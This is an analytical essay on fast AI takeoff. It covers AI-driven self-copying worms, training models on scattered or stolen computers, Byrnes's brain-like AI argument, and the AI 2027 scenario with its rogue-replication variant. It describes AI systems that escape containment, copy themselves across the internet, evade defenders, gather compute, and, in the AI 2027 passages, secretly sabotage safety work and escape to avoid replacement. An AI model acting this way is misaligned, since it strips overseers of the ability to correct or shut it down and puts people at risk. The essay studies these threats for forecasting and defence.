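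Palisade has also built a public simulator that assumes an unlimited supply of targets. In the simulator, Claude Opus makes 13,000 copies in 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. That figure is too high even if there are enough targets, because the copies were of a weaker model than Opus.

Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre chips over four years, most of them with enough memory to run their model. A worm with 100,000 copies would need less than 1% of these. It is less clear how many an intruder could reach, since many are in data centres with professional security teams.

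The Toronto worm's 38-hour doubling time is even less certain, because it is an average over little more than four doublings on a network of 33 machines. The worm's growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed as it ran out of easy targets, so it didn't double at regular intervals. If it had kept adding machines at its average pace over the first five days, it would have taken more than 80 years to reach 100,000. The fixed pool of chips may partly explain why growth didn't accelerate, since extra copies brought no extra computing power for planning attacks. A worm that captured its own chips could speed up as it grew.

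In other ways, the Toronto test was too easy. Every machine had at least one weakness, none had active defences, and nobody was trying to remove the worm. On the real internet, the worm would have to search through many well-protected machines to find each vulnerable one. Its doubling time there could therefore be much shorter or much longer than 38 hours.

At Slammer's speed, only defences that already run automatically can limit the spread. Palisade's idealised pace would produce two copies after an hour and about 2,300 after ten, so people would have time to act if they noticed early. Cloud companies could switch off infected servers, and network operators could block traffic to and from known addresses, much as they did within an hour in 2003. But 15 hours is too short for most organisations to test and install patches, and it can easily fall within a weekend, as Slammer's outbreak did.

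An AI-driven worm would be harder to notice early than Slammer, which was soon making 55 million connection attempts per second across the internet. A few dozen AI copies would be far less conspicuous. Air and colleagues list some signs defenders could look for, including large file transfers, network scanning and unusual chip use. Arntz (2026) says in *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns* that large transfers and constant communication between household devices would make a worm easier to detect, while the devices' weak hardware could slow it down.

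With 26 days, defenders would have time to study captured copies, share descriptions of the worm's behaviour, put barriers between parts of their networks, and patch the weaknesses it used most. The Code Red outbreak suggests that owners can fix more than half of the vulnerable machines in under two weeks once a worm is in the news. But an AI-driven worm would be harder to clean up, because any surviving copy could break back into a cleaned machine through a different weakness.

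Companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion. Even at the Toronto worm's average pace, that would be too slow to stop its growth, because copies would have to be removed within 55 hours on average. But after ten days there would be only about 80 copies, and once one company had identified the worm, it could tell the others what to look for. The outcome would therefore depend more on how quickly the first company finds the worm, and whether it tells anyone, than on how quickly a typical company finds an intruder.

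Guan and colleagues expect this window to shrink as chips and models get faster. If planning took a tenth as long and the other steps took almost no time, the 26 days would fall to less than three.

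## Whether an AI could keep improving on scattered computers

A worm's outbreak could become a takeoff only if its copies of the AI improved, and the main way to get a much better model is to train one. Several groups have trained models on computers scattered across the internet with the owners' consent, which provides some evidence of how well this works under good conditions.

### Why training needs fast connections

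Running a model uses little network bandwidth. A copy that fits on one machine doesn't need to exchange data with other copies. If a copy is split across several machines, each machine runs some of the layers and passes on only their results. In a model whose layers are 5,120 numbers wide, that is about 10 kilobytes per token (a word or part of a word), which takes less than a millisecond to send at 100 megabits a second. Delays between the machines slow the model but don't stop it from working.

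Training is harder because many chips have to update the same model together. Each chip works through its own share of the text and calculates how the weights should change. The chips then combine their results so that they all continue from the same weights. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Training one of today's leading models takes hundreds of powerful devices, as the survey *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) notes, and often far more. Meta used 16,384 H100s for the largest Llama 3 model.

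The smallest model that copied itself in Palisade's experiment has 27 billion parameters. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, its weights take up 54 gigabytes. A full set of changes to the weights is just as large, and sending it takes about 72 minutes at 100 megabits a second. Inside a data centre it takes a fraction of a second, because chips in the same server can exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, as Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues explain in *Agora* (2026).

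A worm has to wait those 72 minutes only once per copy, but ordinary training has to exchange data after every step, so a run of 60,000 steps would spend more than eight years just sending data. Larger models would take even longer. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, in this simple way over typical home connections would take 5,000 years.

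Training also takes more memory than running a model. The 27-billion-parameter model can run on a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter instead of two, because it keeps the proposed changes and running averages of past changes as well as the weights. That comes to 432 gigabytes, or at least six H100s, not counting memory for the text being processed. Many machines that could host a copy of an AI therefore couldn't train it, even if nobody else was using them.

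### Training runs spread over the internet

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that makes the exchanges much less frequent. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the groups combine their changes. Epoch AI reports that this cuts the data sent by a factor of 500 with only a small loss of quality. In the 27-billion-parameter example, 72 minutes of sending spread over 500 steps averages less than nine seconds per step. Rounding each change to 4 bits reduces that to about two seconds.

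The loss grows with the number of groups. Going from one group to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a data centre for the same result. The method works very well with a few groups and good connections. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a later version trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States and matched the quality of training in one data centre. But those regions had links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which few homes have.

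The startup Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model. Up to 14 groups, with 112 H100s between them, trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent about eight minutes exchanging their changes to the model.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest completed run of this kind known as of early December 2026, which produced a 72-billion-parameter model. Each participant sent only the largest 1/64 of its changes, rounded to two bits, and added what it left out to later updates. The exchange took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, so the chips were busy about 94% of the time. The finished model scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text.

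That is a success for the method, but Llama 2 came out in 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter, describes Covenant-72B as the kind of model people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024. The computers that trained it were also less scattered than "internet" suggests. On average, 17 participants contributed to each round, and each needed at least eight B200s, which are among Nvidia's most powerful data-centre chips.

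Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, mostly on gaming and workstation cards. They divided the model into seven parts, so no machine had to hold all of it, and compressed the data passing between the parts about a hundredfold. Over 40 days in May and June 2026, 330 outside machines took part, about 60 at a time, and they joined or left nearly 1,300 times. The run was 63% as efficient as training on H100s in a data centre. This is the best evidence so far that many unreliable machines can train a useful model together.

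The number of parameters is a poor measure of how much training a model has had. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, so the total compute also depends on the number of tokens. Orion-100B was larger than Covenant-72B, but its team stopped training it after two days because of the cost, as Cruz reports in *Orion-100B*.

| Run | Hardware | Parameters | Tokens | Calculations |
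|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | up to 112 H100s | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Pluralis-8B | mostly gaming and workstation cards | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | about 17 groups of eight or more B200s | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Orion-100B | 48 A100s in five data centres | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ |

### The gap to a frontier run

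In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute behind Grok 4, one of the largest models at the time. The gap is roughly the same for Covenant-72B. Its rounds add up to about 80 days, so the same machines would need more than 200 years for a run with a thousand times the compute.

Epoch AI found that the compute used in training runs over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. It calculated that internet runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. The twentyfold growth doesn't seem to have continued in 2026. Another year of it would have produced a run of around 10²⁵ calculations, about 20 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B, and there is no sign of one.

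Epoch AI thinks getting enough chips is a bigger obstacle than the connections between them, because developers haven't yet combined all the known ways of sending less data. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulated proteins on people's spare computers. At its peak, it could have done 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in 100 days, about as many as it took to train GPT-4. A network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's, worth about $30 billion, could manage a frontier training run. Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet is unlikely to catch up this decade.

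A rogue AI could try to seize chips instead of persuading people to lend them. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, and that the largest data centres each had the equivalent of about 300,000. An AI that seized 1% of the stock would have about half as much compute as one of those data centres, enough for a serious training run if it could keep the chips.

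Stolen machines would be difficult to keep. The training runs described above depended on the owners' cooperation and on a lot of central management. The Pluralis team checked each machine's memory and connection before letting it in, decided which part of the model it would train, and used its own machines for the first and last parts. Training suffered when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in an exchange, though it recovered once the failing ones were gone. Stolen machines would also have to send data to each other for weeks, and their owners would likely notice that expensive chips were busy.

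On the other hand, defenders would have no single site to find. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large training sites appeal to regulators partly because they are easy to detect, and training over the internet could weaken that advantage. A patient AI might therefore train a model on a small, hidden network. But training a frontier model on stolen computers looks implausible at present, and even a data centre couldn't finish doing so during a takeoff that lasted only days.

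### Improving without a large training run

An AI could improve the tools it uses without changing its weights, which takes almost no compute. For example, notes helped later copies of Anthropic's household-device worm. But such notes mostly help with tasks the model can nearly do already, and Ord expects the gains from better tools to run out soon.

Light fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model instead of training a new one, would be easier to do on scattered computers. Some methods keep the original weights fixed and train a small add-on, often less than 1% of the model's size. At 100 megabits a second, a 1% add-on for the 27-billion-parameter model would take 43 seconds to send, while the full model would take 72 minutes. This kind of fine-tuning can teach a model a skill or remove its refusals, but it usually doesn't turn a weak model into a strong one.

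Reinforcement learning, which companies use to make models better at reasoning, is more promising for a scattered AI. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Much of the work is producing attempts, which only requires running the model. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model this way. The machines producing attempts used four times as much compute as those doing the training. Each machine still needed updated weights from time to time. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

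Scattered machines can also improve a model by competition. In Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, participants started from the best model so far and separately trained challengers. A challenger replaced that model only if it was measurably better at predicting text, which happened in 203 of 2,163 contests over 70 days. Copies of a rogue AI could do something similar without constantly exchanging data, but they would throw away most of their work, and each machine would need enough memory to train the whole model.

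Using smaller models may be the easiest way for an AI to keep improving on scattered computers. Epoch AI found that a gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models for particular tests. The best open-weight models of any size are closer, averaging four months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index since January 2026.

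An AI might therefore improve by downloading a newer model. This would take much less computing than training one, which makes the 5,000-year calculation less reassuring than it looks. But the AI would depend on companies to do the research and publish the results, so it would lag behind them and couldn't overtake them. It would also be handing its work to a different model, which might refuse to continue. Training small models from scratch isn't a good substitute. In *Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale* (2026), two of Nvidia's desktop AI computers, joined by a 200-gigabit cable, took four days to train a 0.9-billion-parameter model. Covenant-72B had about 17,000 times as much training.

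An AI with money could avoid the slow connections between scattered computers by renting chips in a data centre. Cruz gives a mid-2026 price of about $50 an hour for a server with eight B200s. Renting 17 of these servers for 80 days, roughly what Covenant-72B used, would cost $1.6 million, which a successful criminal group could afford. A run a thousand times larger would cost $1.6 billion, and an anonymous customer probably could not place an order of that size.

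### The dispute over rogue AIs and compute

In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum in May 2024, Segerie argued that too little attention was going to AI systems that could copy themselves, cover their own costs and adapt. If a chip costs a dollar an hour and an AI can reliably earn more than that, it can keep paying for new copies. Segerie expected the number of copies to level off eventually, but thought they would be very hard to eliminate because a single hidden copy could restart the spread. If such an AI could also hide and resist shutdown, Segerie gave a 60% chance of a gradual and irreversible loss of control.

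One critic in the comments was not convinced. The critic argued that rogue AIs would have to operate on the fringes of society, constantly evading people trying to shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading companies' models with far less compute. If they began spending a lot of money, they would have to fool the police too. The critic thought a superintelligent AI could do all this, but was more worried about the millions of AIs that companies would by then be using for sensitive work, including research on better AI.

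Others replied that cutting rogue AIs off from chips would be harder than the critic supposed. An AI could recruit people to buy gaming cards in shops, or set up fake startups to order better ones. It could also split into hundreds of separate cells, so that finding one wouldn't expose the rest. The week before, one participant had rented three servers with eight H100s each without any identity check. Another estimated that 20 such servers, with ordinary data-centre connections, could run a 10-terabyte model at 20–25% of the chips' capacity, which is wasteful but usable. The estimate did not cover training.

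The two sides were closer than they sounded. The participant who made the most detailed case about buying chips claimed only that rogue AIs of roughly human ability might be hard to shut down completely. That participant expected the world to be able to deny them most of the chip supply, and didn't expect them to match a well-funded company. Later evidence supports both parts of this view. An open-weight model can copy itself to a rented server for a few dollars an hour, but the largest training run over the internet has used a tiny fraction of a frontier company's compute. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, it spends $1.6 million, the cost of a run like Covenant-72B, about every 20 minutes.

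The growth equation for AI research gives a rough estimate of how much this would slow a rogue AI. An AI with a thousandth of a company's compute and equally good software would improve 16 times more slowly if λ, the exponent on compute, is 0.4, and 63 times more slowly if it is 0.6, the two values used in the earlier examples. It could copy whatever the company published but would keep falling behind on everything else.

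One of the critic's opponents worried that if governments agreed to slow AI development because it had become dangerous, rogue AIs might keep improving and overtake everyone. The opponent guessed that powerful rogue AIs might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work. The critic answered that governments able to organise such a slowdown could also restrict rogue AIs' access to chips. The opponent agreed that this would reduce the risk, but thought that cutting off the AIs completely might be considerably harder than slowing AI companies.

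The growth equation suggests that a rogue AI with a thousandth of a company's compute would make less than a month of the company's normal progress during a one-year pause. A pause would therefore be fairly safe from it if it were short, but not if it lasted decades. The calculation also assumes that AI will keep needing enormous amounts of compute, which Steven Byrnes, for one, doubts.

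## Steven Byrnes's case for a sudden jump from a new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, studies how the brain learns and how to ensure the safety of AI that learns in a similar way. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he defends a scenario in which a small team with very little compute builds an AI that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent, meaning it works things out much better and faster than people in almost every field. He calls this a "brain in a box in a basement" and says most AI safety researchers consider it very unlikely or already disproved.

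Byrnes thinks language models will never become superintelligent, although most people who expect a fast takeoff expect it to come from them. He expects someone to discover a different kind of AI whose learning is more like the brain's, probably in 5 to 25 years, though he says nobody knows when.

### What the brain is evidence for

The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes regards it as more or less a single learning method that starts from scratch. He argues that the method has to be fairly simple because our 25,000 or so genes also have to describe the rest of the body. Yet people used this one design to invent farming, science and rockets. He concludes that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that developers of language models make up for the lack of it with enormous amounts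 of compute and research.

Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AI could match a person's ability and speed on about one gaming chip, and that the same chip could train it from scratch. He expects the training to take a thousandth of the compute that the largest language models needed in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10²², slightly less than it took to train Pluralis-8B on scattered gaming and workstation cards. One commenter roughly estimated that a person's brain does more than that in a lifetime, 3 × 10²³ calculations, which is still less than it took to train Covenant-72B. The commenter estimated that 3 × 10²³ calculations cost $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 five years later.

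The brain is strong evidence that general intelligence doesn't need a power station or a copy of the whole internet, but much weaker evidence that it could run on gaming chips. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. If an AI needed one byte for each, it would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s and take nine days to send over a gigabit connection. In his estimate, Byrnes assumes that the useful part of the brain's work is far smaller than its wiring suggests. He bases this on his own views about what the brain computes, which he doesn't defend in the essay. The brain also shows only how little it takes to run a good learning method, not how hard it is to find one, which took evolution hundreds of millions of years.

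### From unimpressive to superhuman

Byrnes thinks that once the new method does anything impressive, it will need at most 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence. Fifteen people could do that in two years. He contrasts this with AI 2027, a well-known forecast, which he reads as estimating millions of person-years for the same step.

His main reason is that the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models learn mostly by imitating human text. This makes them useful early but does little to take them beyond what people know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did by playing Go against itself, so it would be useless for most of its development. By the time it could do something language models can't, it would have nearly everything it needed, and a larger or faster version would soon overtake people.

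Byrnes thinks going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take two years at most, and he wouldn't rule out it happening in a single training run. He expects each run to take a couple of weeks on perhaps ten H100s or more. By his own compute estimate, ten H100s working at 40% of their peak speed would need about two months, so a two-week run would take about 40, which is still few enough to be cheap and inconspicuous.

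None of this requires recursive self-improvement. Byrnes cites Bostrom's formula, in which the speed of AI progress is the effort people or AIs put in divided by the difficulty of making improvements. He expects a fast takeoff because the difficulty will be low, whereas other forecasters expect one because AIs doing research will multiply the effort. Estimates of r and Ord's limit on generation time therefore have little bearing on his argument.

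### What it would change about the internet scenario

If Byrnes is right, today's hardware would no longer do much to stop an AI from spreading and improving over the internet. A copy small enough for a gaming card's 24 gigabytes of memory would take about three minutes to send over a gigabit connection, and a huge number of home and office computers could run it. It could train better versions of itself on a few captured machines, without sending data between thousands of them. The poorly defended internet would again be the hardware overhang that Yudkowsky described in 2008.

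Byrnes's "central expectation right now" is that a superintelligence will escape onto the internet in a world otherwise much like today's. In the comments on his essay, he guesses that it could steal or earn large sums and break into almost every computer system within days or weeks. One reader objected that it would still depend on power stations and supply chains run by people. Byrnes replied that a few chips with solar panels and remotely operated robots could keep going and slowly rebuild. The reader accepted this, but both were assuming that a superintelligence would exist.

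Byrnes expects very little warning. For up to two years, the method might look like one more niche research topic. In an online debate in October 2025, he added that someone might have discovered it ten or more years ago and still be developing it in obscurity. Governments that monitored large data centres would probably miss it, because tens of thousands of groups could train such an AI once the method was known. The leading group might slow down for safety tests, but he thinks this would gain months at best.

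### Objections and Byrnes's answers

One objection is that if such a powerful method existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much money at stake, but lists some inventions that came surprisingly late, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. These are poor comparisons, because nobody was spending billions of dollars to find them. His example of nuclear chain reactions is better, because nobody could build one until physicists understood the atom well enough, and AI researchers may be missing a similar piece of understanding. The delay may also be partly because few researchers could afford experiments on the scale of a human lifetime until compute became cheap.

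A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that newer language model designs, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, match the transformer but don't do much better, and concluded that the design hardly matters and most gains come from scale. The essay's closest answer is that transformers and an older design, the LSTM, improve at different rates as compute grows, so the method can matter a great deal. Another commenter suggested that the newer designs might share a limit because they share a basic approach. This is a good reply, because these designs all learn to predict text, so their similar scores are weak evidence about an AI that learns in some other way.

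The evidence that scale matters is firmer. Previous research had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations from that period on small training runs and could account for less than a tenfold gain. The team's own summary, MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the gains to innovations that help more as compute increases. A new idea tested on a small amount of hardware might therefore achieve little until someone ran it in a data centre.

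Byrnes uses the same research to argue for a sudden jump. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), he estimates that, apart from the transformer, better learning algorithms have made training at most about ten times more efficient since 2018. He takes this as a sign that researchers quickly get close to the best a method can do, so a new method wouldn't need years of refinement. As a check, he looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 but costs $73 to train instead of about $43,000. He guesses that this 600-fold saving came from cheaper hardware (6 times), better data (8 times), better learning algorithms (5 times) and tuning for particular hardware (2.5 times).

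Other estimates are far higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, finds that the compute needed to match a given level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold each year between 2023 and 2025. Part of the gap arises because MIRI counts the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, which Byrnes puts in a separate category. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argued that these stages belong in the total because they let a small model match a much larger one. If that's right, language models went through a long period of refinement, and a brain-like AI might too. Byrnes doesn't consider the history of language models very strong evidence either way. Transformers also needed years of growing compute to become impressive, so his argument works only if the new method needs very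 little compute.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a more serious problem in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. New methods usually start out much worse than they end up, and Greenblatt suggests that early brain-like AIs might need a thousand times as much compute as a brain. On the lifetime figure above, that is 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, close to what the largest companies already use for a single model. A company could therefore run a crude version in a data centre well before anyone could run a good one on a gaming card. Greenblatt expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before the gaming-card version becomes possible. Companies could also combine the new method with language models, which would make progress even smoother.

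Byrnes replied that a crude version wouldn't seem impressive if language models could already do everything it could. He also thought that mixing in imitation would hold the new method back. He compared language models to the older Go programs that AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, overtook. Greenblatt answered that this comparison implies a very different future, in which language models first automate much human work and the new method then needs a year or two and vast computing resources to beat the best people.

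Another commenter argued that evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain might rely on, say, 20 separate innovations. An AI with only some of them might be no more capable than an unskilled worker, or very expensive to run. Byrnes thinks an AI that lacked essential parts wouldn't impress anyone. This explains why the early work might go unnoticed, but not why the last few innovations should be easy. He says he can't think of anything that could hold up progress at that stage, but that is a weak reason to expect no obstacle in a method nobody has seen.

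Greenblatt gives a 3% chance to a strict version of the scenario, in which a team using less computing power than 32 H100s goes from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group builds powerful AI. Greenblatt gives about a 10% chance to a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and thinks people in AI safety somewhat underrate that possibility.

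### What has happened since

In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (Byrnes, 2026), Byrnes estimates that reinforcement learning might supply only 0.01% of the information a language model gains, even if it uses half the compute for the model. He accepts that this small part can matter a great deal, for example by raising a model's success rate on a task from 0.1% to 90%. But he still believes that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models can't, "not now and not ever".

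Language models have since done several things that might have seemed beyond that limit. In October 2025, Byrnes agreed that a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2 could still tell a person from a language model. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on it, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test (quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz, 2026). Byrnes's 2025 essay also cited the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as a problem still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. Claude at first produced only a related result, but in November 2026 it and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis itself, as Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and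 Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

These results don't refute Byrnes, who expects language models to do best where they have plenty of human ideas to learn from and a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics. Discussing earlier AI proofs, he noted that mathematicians could quickly fit them into what they already knew, whereas AlphaZero went beyond centuries of human knowledge of Go in three days. But mathematicians had been trying and failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. Proving it is a much bigger step than those earlier proofs, and it makes "not ever" harder to defend.

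It is also more plausible now that language models will find the new method themselves. In 2025 Byrnes expected them to be ordinary research tools, comparable to Google or programming software. That already looks like an underestimate, given METR's evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Who makes the discovery would affect how much warning there is, though Byrnes doubts that it matters, because the jump afterwards would be just as dangerous. If a large AI company made the discovery, security staff and outside evaluators would be watching, and the world would already be taking powerful AI seriously. The company could also run far more copies of the new AI than a team in a basement could.

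### Testing a claim about an undiscovered method

The clearest confirmation of Byrnes's case would be a small AI that mastered a new field on a few chips, without human examples to imitate. On his account, that might happen less than two years before superintelligence, or almost at the same time, so the evidence could come too late to be much use.

His view is also difficult to refute. If language models became superintelligent first, he would be wrong about them, but a simpler method might still exist. He says they will never, for example, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, so a language model that did this would be strong evidence against him. But he admits that he finds it tricky to derive concrete predictions about future models from the limit he believes in.

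Researchers can test some of the premises separately. Neuroscientists might discover how the cortex learns and how much computation it needs, which would support or contradict the gaming-chip estimate. AI researchers can measure whether small models are getting closer to learning from as little experience as people do, and whether new learning methods improve gradually or suddenly.

Byrnes's claim is hard to test because he expects few signs of the new method until late. Someone who thinks no such method exists would also expect few signs, so the lack of them favours neither view. Other evidence counts slightly against Byrnes. Greenblatt notes that people who expected gradual progress predicted huge investment in AI, while the view that progress would be sudden implied almost nothing about investment. Greenblatt thinks the investment that followed shifts the odds towards gradual progress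 by a factor of about two, which would lower a 10% estimate for Byrnes's view to about 5%.

The brain makes it unreasonable to dismiss the idea of a much better learning method. But in the full scenario, the method must also run on very little hardware and need almost no refinement, and a small team must find it before a large company does. Nobody can yet measure any of these requirements, and each makes the scenario less likely. A probability of a few percent therefore seems reasonable for the basement version, and a higher one for a sudden jump inside a large company, though both figures are very uncertain. In the October 2025 debate about whether human-level AI could arrive by 2032 if language models didn't get there, Byrnes objected to an estimate of below 0.1% but said he would have accepted one of below 20%.

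## A written scenario checked against events: AI 2027 and its rogue-AI variant

Byrnes's scenario is hard to test partly because it makes few dated predictions. Other writers have described a takeoff day by day or month by month, with enough numbers to check against events.

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (Gwern, 2022) is an early example. In this short story, an experimental AI called Clippy becomes far more capable during a training run while the researcher in charge is asleep, and copies its weights to a machine outside the company. Within a week it has acquired several hundred million dollars in cryptocurrency and is spending $50 million an hour on rented computers. It takes over a billion devices and wipes out humanity, all within about a month.

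All four links of the internet scenario hold in this story. Gwern offered it as fiction that might "help stretch your imagination", but some of its details can be compared with reality. Clippy's weights are 50 terabytes, which would take more than four days to send over a gigabit connection but only about an hour at 100 gigabits a second. Clippy also improves itself by training across scattered computers with poor connections, which is much harder than the story makes it look.

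### A takeoff inside a company

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a more serious attempt at prediction. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got comments from more than 100 people. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI does a growing share of the company's research.

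With this help, in early 2026 OpenBrain improves its algorithms 1.5 times as fast as people could alone. It does so ten times as fast by June 2027 and about fifty times as fast by September. It has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027 and a superintelligent one in December. Those nine months are short enough to count as a fast takeoff, and it happens entirely in the company's own data centres.

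Escape onto the internet plays only a small part in AI 2027. In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that a model called Agent-2 might be able to copy itself to other servers and avoid detection if it escaped. Agent-2 never tries to, but Chinese spies steal its weights a month later, and China runs the model in its own data centres. By September a later model, Agent-4, is secretly working against OpenBrain. It has no reason to leave, because the company trusts it and will let it design its successor.

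OpenBrain's researchers then find evidence that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety work. In *AI 2027*'s darker ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Agent-4's successor gains control of the country through good advice and ordinary lobbying. People notice the danger in time to act but decide not to, so faster detection would not have saved them. In the other ending, they slow down and humans stay in control.

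AI 2027 aimed to predict accurately and start a broad debate, and its writers planned prizes for the best alternative scenarios. It recommends neither of its endings. At publication, the writers thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI, but their median dates were somewhat later. They also thought the changes described for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

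### The rogue-AI variant

Alvin Ånestrand, who writes a blog about AI forecasting, published an alternative version called *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025). It keeps many of the original events but adds AI systems that copy themselves across the internet from mid-2026.

In this version, a developer builds the first AI capable of spreading on its own in early 2026. About six months later, somebody releases an open-weight model that can do the same. Some people run it carelessly, and others deliberately send it out with some cryptocurrency and instructions to multiply, so the spread doesn't depend on any AI deciding to escape.

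In the scenario, there are about 100,000 rogue AIs by November 2026. A stolen or leaked copy of Agent-2 then replaces most of them, and their number grows to about a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by the middle of the year. The early growth is slow compared with computer worms. Even starting from a single copy, the population would need to double only about every nine days to reach 100,000 in five months, whereas the Toronto worm doubled every 38 hours on its small test network. The scenario's more demanding assumption is that so many copies could find computers to run on and keep them.

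Ånestrand divides the November population by motive:

| Main aim | Share of rogue AIs |
|---|---|
| Earning money | 70% |
| Cyberwarfare | 20% |
| Miscellaneous goals, some of them kind | 7% |
| Destruction | 3% |

The exact shares are guesses, but the reasoning behind them is sensible. AIs that earn money can pay for more copies, and those built for cyberwarfare start with a government's resources. Defenders concentrate on destructive AIs, which limits how many there are. Many of the AIs that earn money still send their profits to whoever launched them, but Ånestrand calls them rogue because nobody can control them.

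In the variant's first year, these AIs spread without a takeoff because their abilities and numbers are limited. They have too little compute to improve themselves except through fine-tuning and better tools. Ånestrand expects them to trail the best closed models by a few months, as open-weight models do, and adds in a comment on the scenario that Agent-2's size would limit it to a few million copies at most. *What if Agent-4 breaks out?*, which Ånestrand wrote while preparing the variant, describes the rogue AIs of 2026 as "too dumb to be a major concern".

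In the rogue-AI variant, Agent-4 discovers in October 2027 that OpenBrain plans to replace it with a safer model. It escapes, copies itself widely and starts developing its successor on outside computers. In the original, Agent-4 stays because the company trusts it. The comparison suggests that an AI might be most likely to attempt an escape just after its developers decide to shut it down, so the developers should secure it before it can learn of the decision.

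### The variant's 2026 and the real one

Ånestrand was roughly right about when the abilities would appear. By May 2026, open-weight models had copied themselves between computers in experiments, though the targets were easy. In June, researchers showed that an AI-driven worm could spread through a test network. Page (2026) reported in *You can't patch your way out of it* that not all experts saw a reason to panic.

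Events outside the laboratory have gone less far. Sourbut wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026) that AI systems had already broken into other systems and out of their own containment, but that full escape was still hypothetical. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that runaway bots coordinated with each other online in at least one of the summer's incidents.

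The closest public parallel to the variant's money-earning AIs also came in October. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on a malicious agent that looked for exposed AI systems and recruited them to mine cryptocurrency. But an agent that recruits other AI systems is not setting up copies of itself.

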